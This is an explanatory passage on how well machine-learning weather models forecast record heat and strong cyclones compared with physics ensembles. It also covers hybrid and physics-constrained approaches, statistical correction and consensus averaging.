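In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of heat further above the old records, using a score calculated only from the part of a forecast above a chosen threshold. Two days ahead, four learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better than the physics ensemble with the threshold at the old record, and 55 to 62 percent better with it two standard deviations higher. But only 28 cases were that extreme, and the gain came mostly from giving less probability to extreme heat that did not occur. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2, one of the four, did worse than the physics ensemble by another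 measure. For wind forecasts ten days ahead, two of the models lost their lead at the highest threshold.

These findings show that learned models can predict at least some local records. That is consistent with the results of Sun and colleagues, who removed strong storms from the training data everywhere. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be common in another, and the networks learn from the whole globe. The newer models still predict some aspects of an extreme event better than others. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that a DeepMind ensemble predicted position better than the physics ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 cyclones they scored from 2025, but still underestimated peak winds.

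### Does adding physics help?

One proposal is to make networks obey physical equations. Sun and colleagues checked FourCastNet's forecasts against an equation that relates the wind around a cyclone to the change in pressure with distance from its centre. The forecasts violated the equation within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the network had trained on all the data and predicted the strongest storms fairly well. When the training data left out strong storms, the forecasts were far less accurate but violated the equation no more than before. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples were the main problem, and that enforcing the equation might not help.

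They think it is more promising to simulate strong storms with physics-based models and add them to the training data. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that the team behind the study of records also suggests adding simulated extremes, as well as using models that combine physics and learning. The short theory would then supply examples, as it does in ERA5, but of weather that nobody has observed.

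Another approach keeps the physics model and uses a network to correct it. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes a system that pulls ECMWF's physics model towards a learned forecast, but only for patterns more than about 1,900 kilometres long. The physics model works out the smaller patterns. Alet and colleagues report that earlier combinations of physics and learning predicted cyclone tracks better than physics models alone and wind speeds better than learned models alone. None matched the best operational forecasts.

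Much simpler corrections can help too. Wessel and colleagues adjusted the physics ensemble with a standard statistical method based on the ensemble's past errors. This improved its overall score for temperature three days ahead by 14 percent, compared with 17 and 25 percent for the two networks. The adjusted ensemble missed about as few heat records as the networks, but it predicted records almost 40 percent more often than they happened.

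Averaging forecasts provides the clearest evidence that physics models still add something. The US National Hurricane Center combines several models into a consensus forecast. When Alet and colleagues added their network to it, errors in storm position fell by 28 percent on average and errors in wind speed by 6 percent. On its own, the network predicted position better than the old consensus did, but the old consensus was better at predicting wind speed at longer range. Alet and colleagues conclude that conventional models still provide substantial value there.

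Averaging helps because the network and the physics models tend to make different mistakes. If two forecasts have independent errors of the same typical size, their average has a typical error about 29 percent smaller. A forecaster who can run both therefore has a reason to keep the physics model even where the network is somewhat more accurate.
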